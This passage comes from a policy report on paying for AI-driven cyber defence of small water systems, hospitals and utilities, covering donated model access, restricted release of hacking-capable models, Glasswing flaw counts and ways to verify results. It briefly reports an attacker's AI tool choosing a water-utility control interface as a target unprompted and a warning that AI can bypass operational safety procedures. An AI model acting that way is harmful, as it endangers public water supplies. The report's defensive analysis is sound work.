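| Free or cheaper AI | Makers of software that infrastructure defenders already use | At least $1 billion a year for five years, from the AI companies |
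| Early access to new models | Maintainers of important open-source projects | No sum set |

IFP proposes an assistant for system administrators who work alone. It would help install security updates, suggest changes when an update clashes with other software, and write the documentation. IFP cites an average wait of 491 days for critical updates to hospital equipment. The assistant would suit a rural hospital better than a village well, which has little software to update. But IFP also wants some of the money to go towards other uses, such as detecting intrusions.

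IFP values the donated AI at the price customers pay. The companies sell at a profit, so supplying it would cost them much less than $1 billion a year. Split evenly among the 40,000 small water systems, 1,300 critical access hospitals and 2,900 small electric utilities, the donation would still come to about $22,600 each a year at customer prices, more than most of them could use.

Free model access would help developers more. The intrusion detector from the earlier examples costs $1,200 a year to run for each utility. If $300 of that pays for AI and the AI becomes free, the expected return rises from $3 million to about $4.2 million. That is less than the original $6 million development cost, but well above the $3.3 million cost with AI-assisted coding.

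### The case for paying first

IFP expects upfront funding to draw developers' attention to customers they now neglect, and hopes private investors would then pay to expand the projects that worked. It wants the government to fund several projects at once, on a scale that a busy AI industry would notice.

A grant need not cost the funder more than a prize. The detector has an even chance of success, and its expected return is $3 million less than its development cost. A $3 million grant makes up the difference, but half the funded projects fail, so the funder spends an average of $6 million per working detector. A $6 million prize also makes up the difference, and the average cost is the same because the funder pays only for a working detector. But a company with the grant has to raise only $3 million before it starts, compared with $6 million if it competes for the prize. A start-up that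 can't raise $6 million will take part only if there is a grant.

Grants need more supervision. Once the company has the $3 million grant, finishing the detector would cost $6 million and earn an expected $3 million, so the company would do better to stop and use the grant for something else. The funder therefore has to pay in stages and decide when to stop funding a project.

In Howell's study of Department of Energy awards, the best evidence on whether private money follows a grant, small first awards helped far more than larger later ones. That favours many small grants for prototypes. But IFP's $1 billion would pay for more than 6,000 awards of $150,000 each, so most of it would have to go to later, more expensive work, where the evidence is weaker. Investors also want paying customers, so a tool may not get past its first release if small towns still can't pay for it.

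ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on UPGRADE, a programme to build tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment, according to Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*. Security experts work with equipment manufacturers and hospital IT staff, and one team is building simulated hospitals for testing. Including the manufacturers is sensible because hospitals usually can't repair the software in their own devices.

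### Faster data-centre approval as payment

IFP suggests that the government could reward AI companies for early or cheap model access by approving their data-centre sites faster. IFP proposes this as a way to help open-source maintainers, but the same arrangement could cover small operators. Like the priority review voucher for drugs, it would give companies a faster government decision and require no direct Treasury spending.

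Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre will be worth $2 billion more than it costs to build, and that faster approval opens it six months sooner. At 10% interest, the time saved is worth about $93 million. If the donated AI costs the companies $250 million a year to supply, they would need about three such approvals a year to break even. However, the bargain may leave neighbours less time to object and make other applicants wait longer.

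A more direct bargain is possible because data centres use water. More than 4,000 American data centres depend on local supplies for cooling, according to *Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale* (Tisdale, 2026), which the former White House security official gave to a House subcommittee. A permit could require the owner to pay for protecting the water system that cools the building, which would give the owner a reason to make sure the protection worked. Most towns have no data centre, so this would not help them.

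### Differential access

Differential access means controlling who can use an AI model's security and hacking abilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes three versions. A developer can spread low-risk abilities as widely as possible, limit riskier ones to approved defenders, or keep the most dangerous ones for a select few.

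When choosing which defenders get access to a model, the developer considers how much depends on them and whether they can use it securely. A lot depends on a water plant, but a plant with no security staff can't safely handle a powerful hacking tool. Small operators are therefore less likely to get direct access to more capable models.

Restricting a model gives defenders time to fix the flaws it finds before attackers have something similar. Ee and Kraprayoon write that, on past trends, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag the strongest models by about eight months, so defenders have roughly that long. According to IFP, the average critical update for hospital equipment takes twice as long.

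Restricting a model's release can give defenders time, but access alone doesn't make that time useful. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted release to a pandemic lockdown, which helps only if somebody uses the time to make and distribute a vaccine. For a water plant, somebody has to turn the model into a suitable tool, test it where a mistake can't stop the water, and install it. The plant then needs someone who can supervise the tool. Ee and Kraprayoon want the government to decide which defenders need help first, pay for the tools and send engineers to work alongside operators.

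A small water system would struggle to benefit from even unlimited use of a frontier model because it has no source code to search, which also kept it from using the AI Cyber Challenge's tools. The model could explain how to change a factory password, as could the manual, but the operator would first have to know that the password should be changed.

### What the AI companies have offered

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The partners included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, whose software runs on so many machines that one repair can protect thousands of organisations outside the project. People who work on operational technology were annoyed at being left out, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026).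 One person told reporters that those who decided on the first round "weren't thinking in those terms".

On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to power, water, health care and other sectors, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*. It said that for most of the new partners, a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people, so most of them are not small-town utilities. The industrial security company Dragos also joined, noting that developers had built and tested most AI flaw-finding tools on office systems.

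By October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but had not yet reduced the risk enough. Flaws had become easy to find but were still slow to check and repair. Anthropic then started the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides models, threat research and on-site engineers to companies that already protect operational technology. Its 11 founding partners include Dragos and Rockwell Automation, a maker of industrial controllers.

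Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, reports that Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether partners would get the models free or who would pay for the computing. It was also unclear how partners would test repairs without interrupting a utility's service. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, quotes a warning that infrastructure systems are "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

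OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber has a more open policy. Approved defenders get different levels of access, which by June 2026 included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model for security work. OpenAI argues for wide distribution with safeguards that increase with the risk, and has proposed extending the scheme to allied countries. In June, Ee and Kraprayoon judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a concrete plan for turning access into protection where organisations need it most. Anthropic's October programme partly addresses that criticism by sending engineers along with the models, but they go to security companies rather than towns.

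Anthropic's offer to state and local governments comes closer to reaching small operators. The company committed up to $15 million in model credits, and smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. They also get weekly training. The credits pay for publicly available models but not for Mythos, despite the headline of GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026).

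The $15 million covers 150 governments at the maximum award of $100,000 in credits. California and Texas were among the first to join, and Anthropic says that one state's security team found more than 40 flaws within hours. A state has a team that can repair that many flaws, but a town with no computer staff would probably gain more from a technician's visit than from the credits.

### Free programmes for utilities

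Three programmes that started between August and October 2026 offer utilities something closer to a finished service:

| Programme | What utilities get | Size | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Watershed 250 | Free security services from federal and state agencies and private companies | A pilot in Texas | Six months from 31 August |
| Water Watch Center | Threat warnings and information about flaws from five security companies | Small utilities, through the National Rural Water Association | Open since 7 August, no end date announced |
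| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation | Dragos's monitoring tools, with installation and training | $10 million for up to 500 utilities | No time limit |

The White House runs Project Watershed 250 with Texas Cyber Command, a state agency that connects utilities with companies such as Dragos and Palo Alto Networks. The White House had been planning the pilot for months before the July attacks, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). In this sector, a town board may take six months to approve a new service.

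The Water Watch Center is a joint project of the National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, the volunteer group that is paying companies to monitor rural water systems. The Center grew out of a two-year effort that recruited nearly 450 security experts to work with utilities in seven states. FDD describes both the Center and the Texas pilot but doesn't say how many utilities have enrolled in either, so it is too early to judge their reach.

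The foundation, set up by Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute, accepts water, electricity and gas utilities with less than $100 million in annual revenue. Greig reports that 97% of these utilities qualify. The limit is about 700 times the revenue of the average small water system in the earlier example, so utilities that could buy their own protection may take some places. Even if small water systems took all 500 places, the foundation would reach just over 1% of them. Its budget of $20,000 per utility would pay for two years of monitoring at the $10,000 a year assumed earlier. The money may last longer because Dragos can supply its own software for much less than the retail price, but installation and support staff would cost the same.

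### How many operators use free help

The most detailed figures on uptake come from a training pilot for water utilities, run by the nonprofit Cyber Readiness Institute and sponsored by Microsoft. Each utility named one employee to take a free course, write an emergency plan and train colleagues. Microsoft's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* reports that the organisers hoped to enrol up to 200 utilities over two years. Of the 113 that expressed interest, 72 began the course and 43 finished it. The course should take about six weeks, but most utilities needed much longer.

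Staff time seems to be the main obstacle to acting on the training. When the organisers asked participants what might stop them, 26 mentioned a lack of security staff, 24 a lack of money and 13 a lack of guidance. Some said they were their utility's only employee. More than 90% of those surveyed said they understood the basics better, but the survey did not measure whether anyone had acted on the training, for example by changing a password. The institute has since made the programme permanent, according to Microsoft's *New findings show how hands-on support can improve water sector cybersecurity* (2026).

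How utilities heard about the course also mattered. The institute called more than 1,100 utilities, but only a handful started the course. More than half of the utilities that joined through a water association finished, compared with a third of the others.

The pilot is weaker evidence for coaching, which the organisers also credit with success. They give completion rates of 76.7% for utilities with a coach and 23.3% for those without. But 76.7% of the 60 coached utilities is 46, more than the 43 utilities that finished in total. The percentages would be correct as shares of those 43 if 33 had a coach and 10 did not. In that case, 55% of coached utilities finished, compared with 10 of the 12 without a coach. The utilities that declined a coach may have needed one least, so the pilot can't show whether coaching helped.

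The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) pilot mentioned earlier tested in-person help. According to USDA's *Cybersecurity for Rural Water and Wastewater Systems*, the department placed security specialists in Oregon and Vermont and offered security training to its travelling technicians, or "circuit riders", everywhere. Utilities welcomed the visits, but the year's work produced only 24 full assessments, about one for every 12 contacts.

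An older project for municipal electric utilities had a similar result. Its guidance documents were downloaded more than 1,860 times, and 21 utilities received on-site assessments, according to the American Public Power Association (2020). Downloads are a poor measure of use because nobody knows whether people read the documents.

Automatic services require the least effort from operators. CISA's free scans check an organisation's internet-facing systems for weaknesses, and IAPS recommends more services like them. But a scan can cover only the addresses CISA knows about, so it could miss the forgotten modems that made the July attacks possible.

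None of these programmes reports how many operators were still using the help a year later. The strongest sign that small systems will stay with a service comes from a service outside cybersecurity. About 93% of the 502 community water systems served by the Alabama Rural Water Association are members, compared with the 1% of drinking water systems that belong to WaterISAC (Hill, 2026, *Testimony of Eric Hill*). Hill, who manages a water utility in Russellville, Alabama, attributes the high membership to specialists who return to the same plants and know both the operator and the equipment. They mostly help with water quality rules and breakdowns, so small systems may value security help less.

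### A product or a person

Tisdale asked Congress for AI tools for utilities with a single operator. The tools would turn alerts into steps the operator could follow and would work over a slow rural connection. Tisdale also asked for $25 million a year for five years to pay for security circuit riders.

The argument for relying on tools is that there aren't enough people. Security jobs in rural areas take about 70% longer to fill than other computing jobs, and 57% of rural water operators plan to retire within ten years. Tisdale argues for relying on people because tools fail in the field when their designers wrongly assume the operator has an IT department.

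A rough calculation supports using both security riders and AI tools. Suppose that a rider costs $150,000 a year, including travel, and completes one full assessment a week. A bill in Congress would authorise $10 million a year for riders, according to a letter published by the Water Environment Federation. That would pay for 67 riders, who would need about 12 years to visit all 40,000 small systems. Tisdale's $25 million would cut this to about five years. If an AI tool halved the time for each visit by listing the equipment, checking the settings and writing the report, the $25 million would cover every system in about two and a half years.

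This suggests that riders are better first customers for defensive AI than towns. A rider who uses a tool at 50 plants a year can learn it properly and will soon notice if it misses things, which a lone operator can't do. The rider can also change the password before leaving. Much of the problem in the July attacks was that operators weren't using protection they already had, so this may help more than a better detector. Visits can't replace round-the-clock monitoring, because an attack may come months after the last one. Monitoring needs software that runs all the time and someone, probably in a shared centre, to phone the operator when something is wrong.

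Volunteers can fill part of the gap, and 450 of them is a large number for this field. But they have other jobs, and a utility that has just lost control of its pumps needs someone who is obliged to respond. Ee and Kraprayoon mention a proposal for a national service programme, modelled on AmeriCorps, that would train people to install AI tools for organisations that can't afford engineers. The programme would take longer to start than a donation, but it would create paid posts in places that have trouble filling them.

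### When the donor leaves

Donations can end at short notice, and a town that relies on one may end up worse off than before the donation. Anthropic's offer of Claude to all branches of the federal government for $1 ran only to 10 August 2026, according to Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*. A federal agency can find the money for a replacement more easily than a village can. The foundation has promised no time limit, but that promise depends on three companies continuing to pay.

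Public money may be no safer, since the state and local grants have often lapsed. Funding for circuit riders has been more reliable. In May 2026 USDA awarded the National Rural Water Association a new five-year contract for its general programme, which has run for decades (USDA 2026). Donors could make a similar commitment by putting several years of money into a separate fund before enrolling anyone and giving a year's notice before stopping.

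Some help also lasts after the donor's support ends. In 2024 Russellville used a loan from a state water fund to replace a communications system more than 25 years old with one that has a firewall and multi-factor authentication for remote access. The new system will keep working even if every free programme closes, though someone will have to keep it up to date.

### Dependence on one supplier

Companies can also use free tools to win customers. California joined Anthropic's credit programme, and on 8 July it announced a statewide agreement that lets its departments buy Claude at half price, according to the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026). The timing doesn't show that the credits led to the agreement, and the discount may be a good deal. But a company that gives away credits can reasonably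 hope they will lead to sales.

The risk depends on what the operator would have to replace. A well-designed tool can switch from one company's AI model to another's with modest effort, but sensors inside a plant are harder to change. Suppose a town gets two years of free monitoring, after which installing a rival's equipment would cost $5,000. The first supplier could then charge up to $5,000 more in total than the rival before the town would save money by switching. This is the hold-up problem in reverse, because the buyer is stuck rather than the supplier.

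Donors can limit this by agreeing on the later price at the start and letting the town keep its own records and settings. IFP's plan would also let any accredited toolmaker receive the free AI, including those without a grant, so the government's early choices would not decide the whole market. A toolmaker that built on a donor's model would still have an advantage over one that paid to use another company's model, unless most of the large AI companies took part.

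### Competing with free

A company that sells security to small utilities will struggle to compete with one that gives it away. If 500 of the detector's 2,000 expected customers took a free tool instead, its expected return would fall from $3 million to about $2.3 million. Other companies might not enter the market, and if the donation then ended, utilities would have nobody to buy from.

The loss occurs only if those 500 utilities would have paid, which is unlikely for the smallest water systems. This is a reason to set the revenue limit below the foundation's $100 million, which includes utilities that could be paying customers.

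When DEF CON Franklin pays security companies to protect rural systems, those companies earn money from customers they would otherwise ignore and have a reason to improve their products. A company that donates its own software gives its competitors no such income. A funder can therefore give towns free protection and still build a market if it pays several suppliers and lets the towns, or the circuit riders who visit them, choose among those suppliers.

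## Defining and testing what the money buys

A funder who pays several companies to protect small towns needs to know which of them have done it. Advance market commitments, prizes and purchase contracts all pay for a result, so they work only if an outsider can check that result and a supplier cannot easily fake it. Even orphan-drug exclusivity begins only after a regulator has accepted evidence that the drug works.

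Buyers in health and energy can pay for results that can be measured fairly well. Vaccine makers run trials that compare vaccinated people with others, and regulators review the data before a programme buys the doses. A meter records the electricity that solar panels produce. Carbon removal is harder to measure, because nobody can weigh the carbon dioxide that crushed rock has absorbed across a field, so buyers rely on outside bodies to certify each ton.

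### How Frontier approves the certifiers

Frontier, the carbon removal buyers' group, requires suppliers with offtake agreements to work with an approved credit issuer. The issuer writes the measurement rules, called a protocol, assigns independent verifiers to apply them, and issues credits for the tons the verifiers confirm. Frontier's *Approved credit issuers & protocols for offtakes* (2026) reports that the group had reviewed seven issuers by March 2026 and approved four.

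Many of the criteria concern conflicts of interest. An issuer should not sell credits, develop projects or charge fees that rise with the number of credits it issues, since each would give it a reason to issue too many. It should choose and rotate the verifiers itself, so that a supplier can't keep a lenient one. It also needs a plan for its own insolvency, because projects may outlast it. Frontier reviews each protocol separately with outside scientists, so an issuer may have an approved protocol for crushed rock but none for ocean projects.

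However, at least two of Frontier's suppliers must also express interest in working with an issuer, and suppliers might well prefer a lenient one. The scientific review limits that risk.

A security funder could copy most of these rules by paying testers a flat fee, assigning them to suppliers and rotating them. Writing the protocol would be much harder.

### Why protection is harder to certify

Dykstra and Yurcik (2026), in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, compare computer security today with medicine in the early 19th century, when doctors blamed cholera on bad air. In 1854 the London physician John Snow mapped cholera deaths and found they clustered around one water pump. Officials removed its handle and the outbreak ended. Security researchers have no comparable map. Nobody knows how many data breaches happened last year, because organisations define a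 breach differently, reporting is voluntary and many victims never notice. Researchers have not agreed whether the population at risk is people, devices or organisations.

A prevented attack, like a prevented infection, leaves no record. Vaccine trials deal with this by comparing groups, but testing a defensive tool the same way would take an enormous number of water plants. If attackers disrupt 1% of unprotected plants a year and the tool halves that rate, a one-year trial would need about 4,700 plants with the tool and 4,700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If attackers disrupt only 0.2% of unprotected plants, the trial would need about 47,000 plants in total, more than the roughly 40,000 small community water systems in the United States. The count of attacks would also be biased, because plants with good monitoring notice attacks that others miss.

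Attackers also change their methods in response to defences. Dykstra and Yurcik point out that an attacker tries a technique on many targets and learns what works, while each defender sees only the attacks on its own systems. AI may speed this up. *Testimony of Virginia Wright* (2026), given to a House subcommittee, describes an attacker who used commercial AI tools against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, early that year. The AI identified the interface to the control system as a valuable target unprompted and produced a way to attack it. The attempt failed, but a defence tested only against older methods would not have been tested against this kind of attack.

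Dykstra and Yurcik argue that experiments are easier in cybersecurity than in medicine because people can wipe a computer and restart it. This works for an office laptop but can't undo physical damage such as a flooded pump room. They suggest tracking what comes before harm, such as how many systems have known flaws and how long intruders go unnoticed. Most measures a funder could pay for are of this kind.

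### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Paying for each flaw found rewards volume. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard and a ledger of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software, which includes work under Project Glasswing. If a funder had paid $1,000 for each one, the bill on 2 November 2026 would have depended almost entirely on the definition:

| What the funder counts | Number | Bill |
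|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models had found | 37,966 | $38.0m |
| Flaws that outside security firms had confirmed | 6,009 | $6.0m |
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 | $5.1m |
| Reported flaws since patched, on the dashboard | 629 | $0.6m |
| Flaws marked as fixed, in the ledger | 217 | $0.2m |

The last figure comes from an analysis by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Garrity also counted 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed, along with 1,654 duplicates (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Between September and November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

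The comparison is partly unfair to Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, argues that some of the criticism misreads the figures, and that the ledger omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Most of the new findings were also still waiting for a person to check them, so nobody could have fixed them. Anthropic said in October that staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026).

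But a definition that is reasonable on a public dashboard could overpay a supplier if it were used in a contract. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that its share of confirmed findings, 94.2%, includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer won't fix. Maintainers can be much stricter. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, although those reports may not have gone through the outside firms. In November Anthropic lowered three of its published totals after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates, which a supplier earning $1,000 for each report would have had less reason to look for. A penalty for wrong answers, like the AI Cyber Challenge's, would help.

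Paying for fixed flaws is better than paying for confirmed findings, and Anthropic considers patches the more reliable measure. A supplier could still concentrate on trivial flaws or report one flaw as three. It could also claim credit for repairs that would have happened anyway, since the dashboard counts any patch that arrives after a report. The larger problem for small operators is that a maintainer can release a patch that no plant installs. A funder who cares about water plants should count repairs at the plant, though many old controllers will never be repaired.

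### Time to patch

Dykstra and Yurcik note that organisations that patch more quickly tend to face less risk. Paying for speed rewards a supplier for finishing repairs, but average repair time is easy to manipulate. If a supplier fixes nine flaws in five days each and leaves a tenth open for 300 days, the average over completed repairs is five days. Including the open flaw raises the average to more than 34 days. The supplier could also delay recording a flaw until the repair is ready. The measure should therefore count days from when the manufacturer or CISA publishes the flaw, and it should include flaws that are still open.

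A hurried update to operational technology may stop a pump. For controllers, the contract should therefore count isolation as a repair, for example when a technician puts an unpatchable device behind a firewall.

### Compliance with a baseline

A baseline is a short list of required protections, such as changing factory passwords and keeping controllers off the open internet. Payment for meeting it rewards the routine work that would have stopped much of the July campaign. According to FDD, the standards body that the water industry wants would mainly set requirements for utilities serving 3,300 people or more. A funder would therefore need a simpler list for smaller towns.

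Cheating is easiest when a programme checks only paperwork. Wright reports that 66% of the water projects in Idaho's 2026 loan programme committed to designing physical safeguards against cyberattacks, and 85% did so for 2027. That is encouraging, but operators can sign a commitment without following through. Self-assessed scores, like those in Tennessee's programme, have the same weakness.

A funder can check some of the list from outside. In October 2024 the scanning company Censys found just under 400 water-system control panels on the internet. Anyone could view 264 of them, and 40 had no login. Censys told the manufacturer and the Environmental Protection Agency, and by May 2025 fewer than 6% of the systems were still viewable by anyone or lacked a login. Suppliers can't easily fake the results of such a scan, although one could block the scanner's addresses while leaving the panel visible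 to everyone else. Scanning from changing addresses would make that harder.

The Censys case also shows the need for a comparison group. Without one, evaluators could have credited the improvement to any security programme that happened to start in late 2024.

### Authorised test attacks

Paying for performance against test attacks comes closest to paying for protection. In these attacks, known as red-team exercises, specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Project Watershed 250, the White House pilot in Texas, includes red teaming as well as free AI tools, according to *Project Watershed 250 Tests Texas Water Cyber Defenses* (Abdullahi, 2026).

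The tester should choose plants at random, vary the attack and give the supplier no notice. Otherwise the supplier could tune its tool to catch the expected attacks and little else, or put its best staff on duty that day. Suppose a supplier protects 2,000 plants and catches 80 of 100 test attacks, each on a different plant. The share it would catch across all its plants is probably between 72% and 88%. At a hypothetical price of $5,000 per test, this costs $500,000, or $250 for each protected plant. That would add a quarter to a subsidy of $1,000 a plant, so a funder might run full attacks at 20 plants and cheaper remote checks at the rest.

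The tests also have to be safe. Pen Test Partners' *You can pen test OT networks without breaking them* argues that the firewalls and Windows workstations around the controllers almost always withstand ordinary testing. The company has an interest in saying this because it sells such tests, but it also accepts that some devices don't tolerate them. Testers at a working plant could stop once they reach the controllers and test attacks on the controllers elsewhere.

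### Months of monitored service

A month of monitoring at one plant is the easiest unit to count, and paying for it rewards a supplier for staying. DEF CON Franklin's plan to pay companies to monitor rural water systems uses a similar unit. That plan still depends on philanthropic grants, Geller reports, and its founder thinks the federal government will have to take over.

A supplier could collect the monthly fee by leaving a sensor running that nobody watches. Paying part of the subsidy for catching test attacks mostly solves this problem. For example, a funder could pay $600 of a $1,000 yearly subsidy in monthly instalments and the other $400 in proportion to the share of test attacks that the supplier catches across all its plants. A supplier with 2,000 plants that raised its catch rate from 50% to 80% would earn an extra $240,000 a year. One that ignored its alerts would still receive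 $600 a plant each year, so the contract also needs a minimum catch rate below which all payment stops.

A funder may learn more about a small town from a low-tech test than from any of these measures. Wright credits manual operation with keeping water flowing during past attacks, and describes a "Day without Automation" exercise in which staff work out how they would run the plant without its computers. A funder could pay a supplier to help a town complete the exercise, and could watch the staff operate equipment such as valves by hand, which the supplier would find hard to fake.

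### Where the tests could run

Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research site, has run a Water Security Test Bed with the EPA since 2013. The test bed has about 450 feet of water main, a room with household plumbing and a lagoon for wastewater. Researchers have mostly used it to study chemical and biological contamination. In 2024 no large water system with modern controls was available for destructive testing anywhere, according to the Department of Energy's *Schneider Electric WSTB ICS Development*. The department planned to add tanks, pumps and controllers at Idaho, where researchers could attack the equipment repeatedly without affecting customers.

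Wright told the subcommittee that this work had started but that the treatment stages would come later, so the test bed is not yet much use for testing a tool that protects chemical dosing. Idaho National Laboratory's *Water Security* (2026) reports that the laboratory met online with utilities and suppliers on 29 July 2026 to discuss what to build next.

Researchers elsewhere have smaller plants, such as SWaT, a working water treatment plant with six stages and 51 sensors and actuators that produces five gallons a minute (*Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, 2026). At 100 gallons per person per day, that is enough for about 70 people. Many published detection tools rely on data from SWaT and similar sites, but *AI Sandboxes* (2026) rates success there as weak evidence that a tool would protect a different plant, because the layout and the attacker's way in may differ.

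A certificate should therefore list the equipment and attacks used in the test. It might cover controller models instead of whole plants, since many plants use the same few models. The Department of Energy's CyTRICS programme already tests components this way with six national laboratories, and several participating manufacturers also supply water systems. The department also runs a yearly exercise, Liberty Eclipse, in which electric utilities defend a physical test bed against realistic attacks. Water utilities have no equivalent exercise. Running one would show whether an operator working alone can understand a tool's alerts under pressure.

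Frontier's conflict-of-interest rule would cause a problem for the Idaho laboratory, which helps water utilities install Malcolm, a free network-monitoring tool, and has added features for them. The laboratory shouldn't be the only judge of commercial products that compete with Malcolm, but it could run the test bed and leave the scoring to someone else.

### Checking that a tool does no harm

CISA's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, written with Australian and other agencies, warns that AI models of a physical process can drift over time and that AI can bypass safety procedures. It recommends human decisions at key points and mechanisms that fail safely, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*.

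One approach is to give a tool more freedom in steps. At first it only monitors the system. Then it runs in "shadow mode", recording the commands it would have sent so that an engineer can check them. Next it sends only commands that the operator approves, and finally it acts alone. On a test bed, engineers can also feed it false sensor readings or cut the connection halfway through a command.

Testing alone can't settle whether a tool is safe. If a tool runs in shadow mode for 3,000 plant-days without proposing a harmful command, the true rate could statistically still be as high as one in 1,000 plant-days. At 2,000 plants, that would be two harmful commands a day. To be confident of no more than one a year across all of them, the developer would need about 2.2 million plant-days without a harmful command, or three years at all 2,000 plants. Physical limits are a better safeguard. A relay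 that stops a chlorine pump from running above a set speed protects the town even if the software issues a harmful command.

Hospitals need a different kind of limit. A security tool usually responds to an infected computer by disconnecting it from the network. This is sensible for a computer at a billing desk but could be dangerous for a patient monitor that sends alarms to a nurses' station. The hospital's equipment staff should list the devices that a tool may never disconnect by itself, and the supplier should test disconnecting the others on spare units or in a simulated hospital such as the one an ARPA-H team is building. A small hospital may first need to make a complete list of its devices.

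### Who pays when a tool stops a pump

Suppose a tool wrongly shuts off a chlorine pump and the town has to tell residents to boil their water. The town might blame the tool's maker, the contractor who installed it or the company that supplied the AI model, and each of them could blame another or the age of the controller. Software licences often limit the seller's liability to what the customer has paid. For a town that pays only a token fee, that could be almost nothing, so the funder has to set the liability limit in its own contract.

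Existing laws cover only parts of the problem. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive includes software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates individuals, so a utility could not use it to recover its own losses. In the United States, the SAFETY Act of 2002 caps the liability of companies with approved security products, but only for claims that arise from an act of terrorism, so the cap would not apply to a pump that stops by mistake.

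Unlimited liability would drive suppliers away. The intrusion-detector company in the earlier examples earns $1.6 million a year above the cost of serving its 2,000 utilities, so a single $5 million claim would cost it about three years of that margin. But if the chance of such a claim is 1% a year, the expected cost is only $50,000 a year, or $25 per utility. The company could insure against such claims, but insurers have little data on these accidents and would probably charge several times the expected cost at first.

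The fund that Congress set up in 1986 to shield vaccine makers from lawsuits is a useful model. A small tax on each dose pays for it, and injured people can claim without proving that anyone was at fault. A levy on each protected plant could fund similar no-fault payments to towns. If the fund covered everything, suppliers would have less reason to be careful, so a supplier should pay the first part of any loss itself, and all of it if the tool did something outside its approved list of actions. Towns should be required to stay able to run their plants by hand, which limits the damage whoever is at fault.

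### Updating the tests while keeping the promise

According to Anthropic, AI models found fewer than 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025, and this year they have found more than 85%. A contract from early 2025 that required 50% would have been impossible to meet at first and easy to meet now. Better AI also helps attackers. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports research on AI's growing ability to attack the kind of equipment that small operators run, so a detector that passed in January could miss a good share of attacks by December.

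Funders can respond by keeping contracts short, by updating the specification during a contract, or by tying payment to continued performance. Developers need a promise long enough to recover their costs, and these methods threaten it to very different degrees. Take the detector with AI-assisted coding, which costs $3.3 million to develop, and a subsidy that brings in $3.6 million a year over the cost of service if the product works:

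| Terms over three years | Expected return | Does the company build it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed promise, fixed test | $4.5m | Yes |
| Fixed promise, yearly tests that cost $500,000 a year to keep up with | $3.9m | Yes |
| One-year contracts with a 60% chance of each renewal | $3.0m | No |

A test that gets harder is less of a problem for the company than funding that might disappear. This supports the earlier proposal for advance market commitments, in which the funder commits money for several years and a panel updates the tests. A supplier that falls behind would lose its payments to a better one, and the money would stay in the market. The weak point is the assumption that $500,000 is enough to keep up. If a new generation of AI models made the whole design obsolete, the supplier would have to start again, and a cautious company would allow for that before investing.

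Carbon removal has a moderate version of this arrangement. Frontier approved the first crushed-rock rules written by Isometric, an issuer, in January 2025 and a newer version in July 2026. Isometric reviews its protocols on a regular schedule, and outside parties can trigger an extra review. For security, a successful attack on a certified tool or the release of a much stronger AI model might trigger one. Testers could also use the strongest publicly available model in each round of attacks, which would raise the difficulty without changing the specification. Suppliers would know the method in advance but not how hard the next round would be.

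Frequent updates conflict with safety testing because a new AI model can behave differently from the one engineers approved. The contract could allow weekly updates to the part of a tool that monitors the network, since a mistake there would cause a false or missed alarm. The part that sends commands to a pump would not change until the new version had been through shadow mode.

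## What each instrument would cost for small water systems

Small water systems are a good sector for comparing the four instruments because the EPA counts the systems and several recent programmes show what it costs to help one.

### How many systems there are

The United States had 49,738 community water systems in 2021, according to the EPA's *Compliance Evaluation of Community Water Systems in the United States* (2025). About 54% served 500 people or fewer, and 91% served 10,000 or fewer. Small systems are usually defined as those serving 3,300 people or fewer. The Congressional Research Service puts 81% of systems in that group, which would be about 40,300 of the 2021 total.

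The total is falling slowly as systems merge. By July 2025 it was 49,138, according to *Threats to Drinking Water Call for Stronger Regulation and Enforcement* from EDGI, a research group that tracks federal environmental data. That count implies about 39,800 small systems, or roughly 40,000. About 27,000 of them serve 500 people or fewer.

Private owners, such as homeowners' associations, own nearly half of all community systems, so a programme open only to municipalities would exclude many of them. The EPA's report sorts systems by size, owner and water source, but not by whether a computer controls their pumps. Systems operated by hand need no intrusion detector, so a developer could have at most 40,000 customers.

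### What it costs to help one system

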